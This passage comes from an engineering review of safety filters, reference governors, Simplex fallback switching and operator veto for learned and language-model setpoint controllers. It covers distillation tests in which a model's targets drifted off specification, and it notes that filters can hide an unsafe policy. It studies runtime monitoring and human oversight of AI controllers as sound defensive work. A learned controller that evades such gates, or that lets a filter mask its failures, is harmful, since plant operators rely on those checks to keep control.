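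In the tank example, a filter could pass the full 79 °C setpoint at once because it can plan to hold it for ten minutes and then drop to 78.5 °C, with the water peaking safely at about 79.9 °C. But if the filter's computer crashes before the drop, the PID loop keeps the setpoint at 79 °C and the water reaches 80.5 °C. A governor passes only setpoints that are safe to hold indefinitely, so a crash above the loop does no harm as long as the governor's assumptions still hold. That is a good reason to prefer a governor for setpoints, even though it is more restrictive.

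A predictive filter can also fail to find a plan that meets its constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small departures from the model's assumptions can cause this. They add a second calculation with softened constraints. It always has a solution, and it steers the plant back to where the original filter works.

Many simpler filters make the smallest correction needed at the current step, regardless of what corrections will be needed later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of those later corrections, so the filter can act while the current command is still acceptable.

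Designers can train a learned controller with the filter already in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) does this by treating the filter as part of the agent's environment. However, the filter may then hide a bad policy. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026), a paper on heating and cooling in buildings, points out that a policy can repeatedly propose unsafe actions and still record zero violations because the filter corrects them all. It therefore counts violations before and after filtering, and also tests the policy with one of the safeguards switched off. An operator would want both counts, since the count before filtering indicates what would happen if the filter's model were wrong.

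### Checks that learn their own model

Many plants, like BCOOLER's, have no accurate model to check against. Several recent designs learn from data instead. *Safe Learning Reference Governor* (2021), applied to preventing fuel truck rollovers, learns how far the setpoint can safely move and aims to respect the constraints while it learns. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) works directly from recent inputs and measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) builds a predictive filter on neural networks that estimate their uncertainty.

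In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter is a trained policy. Its reward includes a fixed penalty for each violation and a penalty for changing the proposed input. These penalties alone don't guarantee safety, so the guarantee has to come from verifying the filter after training.

A model that keeps changing also invalidates the proof that $\kappa = 0$ is safe. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, study a governor whose model updates at every sample. Suppose the tank's setpoint is 78.6 °C, the request is 79 °C, and new data reveal the larger overshoot of 25.4% while the water is still heating up. The tank now needs a setpoint below 78.6 °C, but the classical formula can only give values between 78.6 and 79 °C.

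Oveissi and Goel let the governor search a wider range of setpoints. If none of them satisfies every constraint, it still applies the one with the smallest predicted violation. Their governor enforced the constraints in three simulated systems, including a fluid-flow problem with 100 variables, but they do not prove any guarantee.

### Language models that propose setpoints

Large language models can also act as the learned controller. Training on text lets them interpret alarms, manuals and instructions in general, but nobody can work out in advance which setpoints they will propose. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), researchers in every field it covers give language models the slow supervisory role and leave the inner loop to conventional control. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), for example, a language model chooses heating and cooling setpoints for five zones of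 a simulated office every 15 minutes.

Tests in real buildings are rare in this research. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Four had evidence from a pilot, and none reported sustained operation. One system described in the review issued setpoints in a real office, using heat maps of the room and comments from its occupants. Neubauer and colleagues judged none of the 66 ready for industry to adopt now.

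Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, used language models to respond to faults in a simulated reactor. PID loops held the reactor's temperature, liquid level and feed flow. When deposits made the cooling system less effective, the temperature loop opened the coolant valve further, but the reactor kept getting hotter. A good response was to lower the feed flow setpoint so that the reaction produced less heat. The software tested each proposal in a simulation. If a proposal failed, the software sent the reasons back to the language model for another attempt. After a fixed number of failures, a conventional fallback took over.

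GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable response in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23 of 30. When the cooling valve was stuck almost closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four of ten runs. In most of the others, it used up its attempts on setpoints that did not bring the reactor back under control. Both are small models, far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can test a response only against faults that engineers have already modelled, and a better language model would not remove that limit.

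### A 30-minute simulation before every setpoint

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), published in July by an independent researcher, tested this arrangement more thoroughly. It used a standard simulation of a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The specification required the top product to contain 99% of the lighter component and the bottom product only 1%. The two are hard to control separately because changing the heating or the liquid returned to the top affects both.

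DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model with openly available weights, proposed setpoints for the two compositions every five minutes. Rosenthal compared four arrangements on the same column:

| Arrangement | Source of the setpoints | What tracked them | Simulation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID only | Fixed at the specification | PID loops | No |
| MPC only | Fixed at the specification | Linear MPC | No |
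| Language model | Language model | The same MPC | No |
| Language model with gate | Language model | The same MPC | Yes |

Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the language model, and comparing the third and fourth isolates the effect of the check, which Rosenthal calls a gate. In both arrangements, the language model's proposals also had to pass a few simple rules, such as that the setpoint for the top had to be higher than the one for the bottom.

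For each proposal, the gate copied the column's current state and simulated the next 30 minutes with the proposed setpoints and the MPC running normally. It checked the result against nine constraints on product purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the result violated any of them, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last setpoints it had accepted. If it had not accepted any yet, the run ended.

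The gate's simulation was an exact copy of the simulated column. Apart from rounding, its only error came from assuming that the feed would stay constant. A real plant would never have such a good model, so Rosenthal's results are close to a best case for the gate.

### Good at new targets, bad at disturbances

Rosenthal first compared the language model with MPC, without the gate, at 16 operating points with different feed flows and compositions. The measure was the total deviation of the two products from specification, added up over time. (The unit is mole-fraction minutes, and lower is better.)

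In one set of tests, the column started away from its specification and had to reach it. The language model's 95th-percentile error was 58.6, compared with 162.1 for MPC. The MPC's linear model is least accurate far from the specification. According to Rosenthal, the language model had a lower error because it could choose intermediate targets that suited the linear model better.

The ratio makes the advantage look more certain than it is. About 416 of the language model's 800 runs in these tests failed. Those runs seem to contribute no error figure, and if so, the comparison is biased in the language model's favour. Rosenthal also did not include a nonlinear MPC or one that adapts to the operating point, which would be the natural choice for such a task.

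In the other set of tests, the column started on specification and its feed changed. The language model's 95th-percentile error was 3.90, about ten times MPC's 0.38, and the uncertainty range for that ratio extends to 16. A smaller test replaced the MPC with PID loops at the normal operating point. After every disturbance, the loops did worse with the language model adjusting their setpoints than with fixed setpoints. When the feed flow rose by 20%, for instance, the median error was 1.02 with the language model and 0.33 without it.

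Much of the damage came from instructions to minimise the error that did not make clear that the error was the distance from the original specification. In some runs, when a disturbance pushed a product off specification, the language model made the disturbed composition its new target. The column moved towards that target, and the language model changed the target again. In one run, the share of the lighter component in the bottom product was heading towards 69% instead of 1%.

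This happened in six out of ten runs at one operating point after a 20% rise in feed flow. With the gate on, the 95th-percentile error there fell from 11.46 to 0.77 and the median from 6.40 to 0.49. At a second operating point with the same problem, the 95th percentile fell from 9.48 to 0.60. Rosenthal then added a single clarifying instruction to the prompt, without the gate. The drift disappeared in all ten runs at each point, and the median error at the first one was 0.13. Correcting the cause worked better than the gate, but someone had to find the cause first, while the gate limited the error without anyone knowing the cause.

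### What the gate let through and what it blocked

The gate did not detect the start of the drift. Suppose the lighter component in the bottom product has risen from 1% to 1.5%, and the language model proposes 1.5% as the target. The limit is 3%, so 30 minutes at that setpoint breaks no constraint, and neither does the next small step. Each step is acceptable on its own, but together they cause harm. A reference governor would have passed the same proposals, because it guarantees only that the plant stays within its constraints, not that the setpoint is the one the operators want.

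By the time the gate blocked a proposal, the last accepted setpoint had drifted close to the limit. Falling back on that setpoint stopped the column from getting worse, but the column did not recover. The products did not return to within 0.1 percentage points of specification during the hour in any of the runs that Rosenthal examined for recovery, with or without the gate.

The gate sometimes even prevented a recovery. In a first batch of runs, seven of its 48 rejections at the drifting operating points stopped the language model from returning to the specification. In one documented case, the gate rejected the change because it was so abrupt that it would have required a negative flow. None of the 47 rejections in a repeat of those tests prevented a return, so the problem may be uncommon. It arises because the gate can only accept or reject a setpoint. A governor would have searched for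 the largest safe step back towards the specification.

In Rosenthal's main test, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. Of those blocks, 534 occurred because the upper limit on the top product's purity was 99%, the same as the specification, and had nothing to do with drift. After several kinds of disturbance, the MPC settled at a purity up to 0.063 percentage points above 99%. The gate treated this as a violation, although such a small excess of purity poses little danger.

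With the feed flow 20% below normal, the gate made the column unusable, ending all 50 runs at the first proposal. That proposal was always the specification itself. The gate's simulation predicted that the purity would exceed the limit by 0.048 percentage points within six seconds, and there was no earlier setpoint to fall back on. Without the gate, the language model had shown no drift at that operating point.

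The margin $\varepsilon$ in a reference governor deals with this situation. If the governor had a safe setpoint to start from, it would have chosen a purity just below 99% and continued operating. Rosenthal's first recommendation is similarly that engineers place the specification inside the limit by at least the MPC's likely error.

The 590 blocks also show why *Who Earns the Safety?* recommends looking at proposals before filtering. In 318 cases the gate usefully replaced a different proposal with the specification. In 221 cases the proposal was already the specification, so blocking it and substituting the specification changed nothing. The other 51 blocks ended a run. At the normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run for three of the five test scenarios, so the language model had no influence after its first decision. Results in those scenarios were as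 good as without the gate or better. After a 20% fall in feed flow, removing the language model's influence in this way reduced the median error from 0.198 to 0.061.

Rosenthal repeated the comparison with MPC using a second language model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, but did not repeat the gate tests. The second model also handled disturbances worse than MPC, though by a factor of about two instead of ten. In the tests of reaching a new target, only 33 of its 800 runs finished. Those 33 had a similar advantage over MPC, but they are too selective a sample to confirm the first result. The evidence on the gate therefore comes from one language model and one simulated column, and Rosenthal leaves trials on a real plant to later work.

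## When does control return to the incumbent controller, and is the return safe?

In the distillation tests, a run ended whenever the gate rejected the first proposal, because the column had no earlier setpoint to fall back on. Most working plants can revert to the incumbent controller. The software has to detect a problem, transfer control and keep the learned controller out until it is fit to return, all while the plant keeps changing.

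### What triggers a reversion

| Trigger | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint breach | A measurement outside its limit | Everything that led up to the breach |
| Lost heartbeat | A program or network link that has stopped | A program that runs but decides badly |
| Stale or implausible sensor | Frozen, missing or physically impossible readings | Slow drift within the normal range |
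| No permitted action | Constraints that rule out every candidate | Constraints that nobody wrote down |
| Low confidence | Conditions unlike the training data | Mistakes that the model makes confidently |
| Poor performance | Rising error or energy use | Harm that the performance measure leaves out |

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Many industrial controllers have a version of this built in. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)*, a reference for a family of industrial network standards, describes a PID block that takes its setpoint from an outside program. If no update arrives within a set time, the block switches to another mode, which engineers call mode shedding. The new mode may use a local setpoint, for example.

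Whether control returns when it should depends on what the block counts as an update. According to a reply in *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a thread on Emerson's user forum, DeltaV sheds the remote mode when the remote value is "not changed" in time. If this is literally true, a learned controller that correctly keeps sending 70 °C for an hour would lose control for no reason. If any message counts, the decision program could crash while a separate communication program keeps resending its last setpoint, and the block would not detect the crash. A counter that the decision program increases every cycle avoids both problems.

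Communication faults are a common reason for reverting. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of advanced controllers at a commercial test site, where failures often came from communication errors rather than the algorithms.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a learned controller for an electricity network that hands control to a conventional optimiser when its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. The designers collect states they know to be critical and set the threshold so that a chosen share of them, say 95%, would trigger the handover. That percentage holds only for the collected states. A new kind of critical state may score below the threshold and leave the learned controller in charge. The rule also doesn't limit how often ordinary states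 trigger an unnecessary handover.

### What to fall back on

Holding the last setpoint is the simplest fallback. It suits a short network fault because the loops keep regulating the plant. It works badly when that setpoint is already wrong, as happened when the distillation gate fell back on targets that had drifted.

A default setpoint is a fixed value that engineers choose in advance. It needs no calculation, but one value rarely suits all conditions. Chilled water at 7 °C may waste power in winter and be too warm on the hottest day. NI's reference describes the same choice between holding the present value and moving to a preset one for the blocks that drive valves and other outputs.

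The incumbent's live calculation adapts to the current weather and load, as BCOOLER's fallback did, but it needs working sensors and must be ready to start at any moment. An engineer can combine the options, for example by holding the setpoint for five minutes after a lost heartbeat and then handing over to the incumbent. After a constraint breach, holding the setpoint would prolong the breach.

### Why a trigger at the limit is too late

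Suppose the heated tank's water must not exceed 80 °C, and a faulty learned controller keeps raising the setpoint at its rate limit of 0.2 °C a minute. The range limit is too wide to stop it. The water temperature lags the setpoint by about 2 °C. The monitoring software waits five minutes to confirm that a high reading isn't noise, and switching back to the incumbent controller takes another five. During those ten minutes, the setpoint alone rises 2 °C.

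If the trigger is at 80 °C, the setpoint is already at 82 °C when the water reaches it. By the time control changes hands, the setpoint is at 84 °C and the water at 82 °C. The peak then depends on the fallback and on how well damped the loop is:

| What the setpoint does after the delay | Peak, first-order loop | Peak, loop with $\zeta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 70 °C | 82.0 °C | 82.1 °C |
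| Returns towards 70 °C at 0.2 °C a minute | 82.6 °C | 83.6 °C |
| Stays at 84 °C | 84.0 °C | 84.6 °C |

For the worst case in the table, the margin below the limit has to cover the setpoint's movement during the delay, the water's lag behind the setpoint, and the overshoot:

$$0.2 \times 10 + 2 + 0.6 = 4.6\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

The trigger would therefore have to be at 75.4 °C, but with a gradual return to 70 °C it could be at 76.4 °C. An immediate jump to 70 °C needs the smallest margin, but the less damped loop then undershoots to about 68 °C.

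Each minute cut from the delay allows the trigger to be 0.2 °C closer to the limit. But a fixed trigger at 76.4 °C would also remove a learned controller that was safely holding the water steady at 78 °C. A better trigger would account for the temperature trend.

### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches between an unverified advanced controller and a simple baseline controller that engineers trust, based on whether the baseline can still recover the plant. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports that the architecture was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for upgrading controllers while they were running. Such arrangements are generally called runtime assurance.

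Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region $R$ as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R,$$

where $\beta(s)$ is the baseline controller's action in state $s$ and $f$ gives the plant's next state. If the baseline takes over inside $R$, the plant stays inside $R$ from then on. The decision module therefore switches as soon as the advanced controller's next action would take the plant outside. The reference governor's safe set is the special case in which the fallback is to hold the setpoint.

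Phan and colleagues' main example is a simulated rover whose baseline controller starts by braking. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 1.6 m/s², the rover needs $0.8^2/(2 \times 1.6) = 0.2$ m to stop. It must also stay 0.2 m away from obstacles, and the designers add 0.01 m for gaps between the sensors. The baseline therefore takes over if the next step would leave the rover less than 0.41 m from an obstacle at full speed, or less than 0.26 m at half speed. Similarly, a tank at 78 °C is recoverable if its setpoint is steady, but may not be if its setpoint is 82 °C and rising.

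*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for delay, which is to shrink the region by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time step. For a slow plant, the engineer would use the full detection and switching delay instead of one time step.

The baseline also needs enough actuator power. *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets its switching threshold strictly below the point where the baseline would demand more than the actuator can deliver. Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas has an even weaker baseline, which can stop the insulin pump but can't remove insulin already given, so it has to take over well before the patient's blood sugar is too low.

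The region is hard to calculate for a complicated plant. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between calculating it during operation, which takes computing time, and approximating it beforehand, which makes the switch more cautious than necessary. Too much caution can keep the switch from happening. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) used one policy to swing up a pendulum on a cart and another to hold it upright. A switching rule based on the calculated region proved too restrictive in the laboratory. In one example, the pendulum swung for 200 seconds without entering the region where the second policy could take over.

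### Handing over without a bump

A transfer is bumpless if the setpoint doesn't jump when control passes from one controller to the other. An incumbent that keeps calculating in the background can easily cause a jump. Suppose the incumbent is a PI controller that adjusts the tank's setpoint to hold a downstream temperature, and the learned controller saves energy by keeping that temperature 0.5 °C below the incumbent's target. With a gain of 1 and an integral time of 30 minutes, the incumbent's integral term grows by 1 °C an hour. After a day in the background, its calculated setpoint would be 24 °C too high.

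The remedy is to reset the integral term at the moment of transfer to

$$I = v - K_p e,$$

where $v$ is the setpoint in force and $e$ the incumbent's present error. The incumbent's first output, $K_p e + I$, is then exactly $v$, and it moves away from there at its own pace. Fieldbus blocks support this by sending their current value back up to whichever controller is about to take over. The learned controller needs the same value when it returns.

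*Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) tested a related method in which a PI controller and a more advanced controller each output only the change in the control signal, and a shared integrator sums these changes. Control passed smoothly between the two controllers, both at rest and in the middle of a transient.

A rule-based incumbent has no integral term to reset. If its rules call for 70 °C and the setpoint is at 79 °C, the software can move the setpoint gradually, which takes 45 minutes at 0.2 °C a minute. A gradual return is sensible after a lost heartbeat. But it prolongs any breach already under way, as the earlier table shows, so after a breach the setpoint should move faster in the safe direction.

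*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids sudden transitions by blending the two controllers' outputs with changing weights. This can work for temperatures and pressures, but not for some of BCOOLER's outputs, such as the number of chillers to run, which must be a whole number.

### Lock-out and re-entry

With a single threshold, control can switch repeatedly between the two controllers, which engineers call chatter. If the learned controller targets 79 °C, the incumbent targets 70 °C and the tank's trigger is at 76.4 °C, the incumbent takes over when the water passes 76.4 °C. The learned controller resumes as soon as the water cools back below that temperature, and the cycle repeats. Chatter wears out actuators and keeps the water near 76.4 °C, which is neither controller's target.

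Hysteresis prevents rapid switching between controllers by making the condition for returning to the learned controller stricter than the condition for leaving it. Phan and colleagues' rover returns control to its neural network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, about twice the distance at which the baseline controller takes over at full speed. Their other method simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control only if the learned controller would not trigger another switch.

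Frequent switching can be dangerous even between two good controllers. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) points out that switching between two controllers can make a plant unstable although each stabilises it alone. A switch can come when one controller's progress is a setback for the other, and these setbacks can accumulate over repeated switches. A minimum time between switches lets each disturbance die away. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates such a minimum for linear systems that alternate between learned and fallback controllers.

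If the cause remains, hysteresis and waiting times only slow the repeated switching between controllers. In the original Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the advanced controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Industrial equipment offers both automatic and manual return. In Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual*, "normal return" keeps the remote setpoint as the block's target mode after a computer failure, while "no return" changes the target mode too. Automatic return is reasonable after a brief network fault, but after a constraint breach somebody should find the cause first.

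The network can also be retrained while the fallback controller is in control. Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points, and the fallback took over in 456 runs. During those periods, the network kept proposing actions and learned from their simulated results. In a separate test of 1,000 starts without the fallback, the original network would have triggered a switch in 100 runs and the retrained network in eight.

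A separate test with an inverted pendulum compared two ways of learning from such interventions. When training recorded only the baseline's replacement actions, the resulting policies proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, but policies penalised during training for their own bad proposals proposed none. A plant's reversion log should therefore include both the setpoint the learned controller proposed and the one that replaced it.

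### Is the incumbent safe?

The mathematical guarantees for reversion all depend on properties of the fallback controller. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) switches to a baseline PID controller when the reward crosses a threshold, and proves that the combination is stable if the baseline makes errors shrink exponentially. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses a learned estimate of future reward to choose between a policy and a fallback, and the combination reliably reaches its goal if the fallback provably does. The rules that run a chiller plant seldom come with this kind of proof, and operators trust them because they have worked for years.

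That experience covers the states in which the incumbent kept the plant, but a learned controller may leave the plant in a different state. For example, if it switches off a chiller just before control reverts, the incumbent can't restart the chiller until its minimum off time has passed, however much cooling the building needs. The incumbent might never have switched the chiller off at that load.

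The learned controller and the incumbent usually read the same sensors. If a supply-water sensor reads 2 °C too low, the learned controller chooses setpoints that are wrong by that amount, and the incumbent may do the same after it regains control. A default setpoint is a better fallback because choosing it requires no sensor reading, but it also fails if the loop that tracks it relies on the faulty sensor.

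The incumbent's settings also become outdated as the plant and its sensors change. Luo and colleagues report that dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's performance over months to years, and that recalibrating a sensor can make its readings jump. BCOOLER's incumbent was freshly tuned and ran the plant every other day. An incumbent that runs only in emergencies isn't tested regularly in this way. Running it one scheduled day a month would reveal many faults but would forgo that day's savings.

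Conventional controls fail too. Stein and Gill, in *data center controls reliability*, write that in their experience major cooling failures in data centres often come from poor controls. In the BCOOLER trials, the incumbent broke some of the same operating constraints as the learned controller, so reverting to it after breaching one of those constraints would not necessarily have ended the breach.

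### Experiments with switching

In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a learned controller on a real fusion machine, which confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The plasma drifts up or down exponentially fast unless a controller keeps correcting it. The learned controller commanded a coil's voltage directly instead of adjusting a setpoint, and everything happened within a second.

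A PID controller ran the start of each pulse, the learned controller took over for a fixed window, and then control returned to the conventional system. The plasma stayed stable during the window in more than ten pulses. For seven of these pulses, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds before the takeover with the first 100 milliseconds after it. The average position error was typically 1–5 mm under both controllers, and the learned controller used less voltage in all seven.

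The evidence on the return is less reassuring. In one pulse the plasma current began to fall halfway through the window, which changed the plant. The position drifted and the oscillation grew, but the learned controller stayed in control because the switch back was set for a fixed time. After the switch, the plasma moved a long way. Xing and colleagues treat that movement as outside the test, so it is unclear whether the conventional controller started from a bad state or would have failed anyway because the current was falling. The BCOOLER analysis also left out the two hours after each handover, the period that would show how well the handovers went.

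In *Synergistic Integration of Reinforcement Learning with Conventional Process Control*, a presentation to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Bhattacharyya (2024) tested gradual switching between a learned controller and a cascade of PID loops. The test used a simulated solid-oxide cell, which can turn hydrogen into electricity or use electricity to make hydrogen. Both controllers calculated actions to control the cell's temperature, and the plant received a weighted sum of the two. The learned controller's weight rose when it performed better than the PID loops, with recent results counting most. If its performance fell, the PID loops regained full control.

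Bhattacharyya reports that performance during training never fell far below that of the PID loops and eventually exceeded it, but the abstract gives no figures. According to the abstract, the PID loops can also perform poorly when the cell switches between making power and making hydrogen. Such a switch is also a likely time for a learned controller to meet unfamiliar conditions, so the fallback may perform worst when it is most likely to be needed.

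An earlier AIChE presentation, *Development of Algorithms for Augmenting and Replacing Conventional Process Control* (2022), used a similar blend on a simulated reactor, but with a weight that depended on the learned controller's estimate of its future reward. If the controller overestimated that reward, it would have gained more authority. The later version uses measured performance, which is safer but shows a problem only after the temperature has gone wrong.

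None of these experiments measures how often a learned setpoint controller returns control to the incumbent in a working plant, and neither Luo and colleagues nor Gamble and Gao published a count. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) shows what such a record could look like. It lists each fault in the trial with its date, the number of participants affected and the fallback used. One fault, a failure to fetch data from the trial's app, recurred on six consecutive days in November, and the trial used each of its three fallback methods at least once.

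## Can operators veto the learned controller in practice?

Operators had a complete veto over Google's first AI system for cooling data centres, introduced in 2016, because it only recommended settings, which a person had to check and carry out. In Google's tests the system cut cooling energy by 40%, according to VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018). Gamble and Gao report that the operators learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But the operators also said that carrying out the recommendations took "too much operator effort and supervision", and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. That request led to the autonomous system of 2018.

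A veto over every move may therefore be removed because of the work it creates. The operators of the 2018 system kept the simpler power to leave AI control at any time.

### Four kinds of veto

An operator can enter each recommendation by hand, approve each one before the software applies it, object within a set time, or only switch the learned controller off. For a controller that decides every five minutes, as BCOOLER did, these arrangements demand very different amounts of work:

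| What the operator does | Routine work | Time to respond | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters each recommendation | Up to 3,456 values a day, at 12 per decision | Five minutes, before the next one arrives | The old setpoints stay |
| Approves each recommendation | 288 decisions a day | Five minutes, before the next one arrives | The old setpoints stay |
| May object to a recommendation | 288 deadlines a day | The length of the objection window | The new setpoints take effect |
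| May only switch the controller off | None, except watching for trouble | Until the plant reaches a limit | The learned controller carries on |

If each check takes one minute, approval takes 4.8 hours a day. At five seconds per check it takes 24 minutes, but nobody can compare 12 values with the state of a plant in five seconds. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on the people who supervise automated plants, cites an experiment in which computer advice made performance worse. The operators still worked out the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

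Approval is more practical for slow decisions. An economic optimiser that runs every four hours needs only six approvals a day. According to *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, plants seldom let commercial MPC and optimisation packages act fully automatically, and operators usually check the results and apply them.

Outside process control, *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) describes a learned controller that recommends transfers, which operators accept or replace with their own. Over 135 days, accepted recommendations made up an average of 74% of the amount transferred each day, compared with 24% over 94 days before the controller's introduction. The operators clearly used their right to refuse, but the figures measure amounts, not the number of recommendations, and they don't show whether the refusals improved the results.

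Letting operators object to proposed setpoints saves work only if they can ignore most proposals. Silence then counts as consent, even if the operator was busy. A long objection window also delays the setpoint. With a five-minute window, the plant applies a decision based on readings that are a full cycle old. Designers could require approval only for large moves, but that rule could easily miss the kind of drift seen in the distillation tests, where the language model moved off specification in small steps.

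Researchers have long ranked arrangements like these on scales called levels of automation. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such models predict how people perform in complex work. The workloads in the table come from simple arithmetic and don't show which arrangement is safest.

### Fifteen minutes to notice, understand and act

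Suppose the heated tank's water is steady at 77 °C, which is 3 °C below its limit, when a faulty learned controller starts raising the setpoint at its rate limit of 0.2 °C a minute. The setpoint reaches the limit after

$$\frac{3\ ^\circ\text{C}}{0.2\ ^\circ\text{C per minute}} = 15\ \text{minutes}.$$

An operator who freezes the setpoint has at most that long to notice the problem, understand it and act. If they freeze it later, the water will settle above 80 °C. Cutting the setpoint sharply would still work for a few more minutes, because the water temperature lags behind the setpoint.

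Much of this time can pass before anything looks wrong. If the loop is first-order with a time constant of ten minutes, the water takes 12 minutes to warm by 1 °C. An alarm that sounds when the water reaches 78 °C would therefore leave the operator only three minutes. An alarm that sounds when the setpoint reaches 78 °C would go off after five minutes and leave ten.

Experienced operators can respond to an alarm in less than half a minute. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* describes an experiment in which 25 pipeline and refinery operators ran a simulated pipeline in one-hour scenarios, with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. They took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*. At the lowest rate, alarms took up nearly half their time. At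 the highest, ten minutes of alarms took about 13 minutes to handle, so a queue formed. The operators kept up with the more important alarms by spending less time on the others. An alarm for a setpoint 1 °C above normal would probably have a low priority, so it could easily end up in the queue.

Operators' alarm load varies by plant and by day. Chemical Processing cites a study of 37 operator consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives higher averages, such as six in oil and gas and nine in petrochemicals, against an industry guideline of one. At any of these rates, an operator would normally reach the setpoint alarm in time. During upsets, the Energy Institute's figures rise to between 180 and 350 alarms per ten minutes. Before an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 10.7 minutes,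 or one every 2.3 seconds, according to Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*.

Responding to an alarm is easier than finding its cause. Adhitya and colleagues asked 61 chemical engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated distillation unit with 23 measurements. Without extra help, the students took 144 seconds on average and scored 0.70 out of 1, even though they could pick the fault from a short list. Trained operators might do better, but no such list exists for a neural network's mistakes.

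Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who had left the tank to the learned controller would need at least 15 minutes just to get that feel.

### What watching does to the operator

An operator with only an off switch must notice when to use it. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments published in 1950 to argue that nobody can keep watching a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

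Judging the controller's decisions is harder still, because operators have to check a system that was installed because it should choose better setpoints than people do. BCOOLER narrowed down around 100,000 candidates in about a minute. An operator can't repeat that calculation and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An operator may catch an absurd setpoint this way but miss one that is half a degree too high.

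Skill also fades without practice. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners make it oscillate. Bainbridge warns that an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a beginner again. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move things when MPC is out of service. Neither source measures the loss. The loss should matter less when the learned controller only chooses setpoints, since the PID loops keep moving the valves after a veto. But if the learned controller replaced the operators' own judgement, they need the skill as soon as they veto it.

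Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice with too little checking. In half of the tests, Adhitya and colleagues gave the students a display that predicted alarms before they sounded. The display cut the average diagnosis time from 144 to 124 seconds, but accuracy did not improve. Among the 20 weakest students, the average score fell from 0.46 to 0.29 with the predictions. This fits the idea that some people rely on a display instead of thinking, though the group is small. The predictions were meant to be correct, so the experiment did not test how often people would follow bad advice.

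Other experiments favour computer support. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied 47 people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. AI recommendations lowered their perceived workload and improved their awareness of the situation. The paper also cites a nuclear study of 32 graduate students in which a support system reduced errors and decision time, each by 25%. Both experiments tested advice during abnormal events, when people already know that something is wrong, but operators supervising a learned controller spend most of their time watching normal operation.

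One way to keep operators involved is adaptive automation, which adjusts how much the machine does as conditions change. A review for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found that this approach generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. More limited research suggested that it also helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures.

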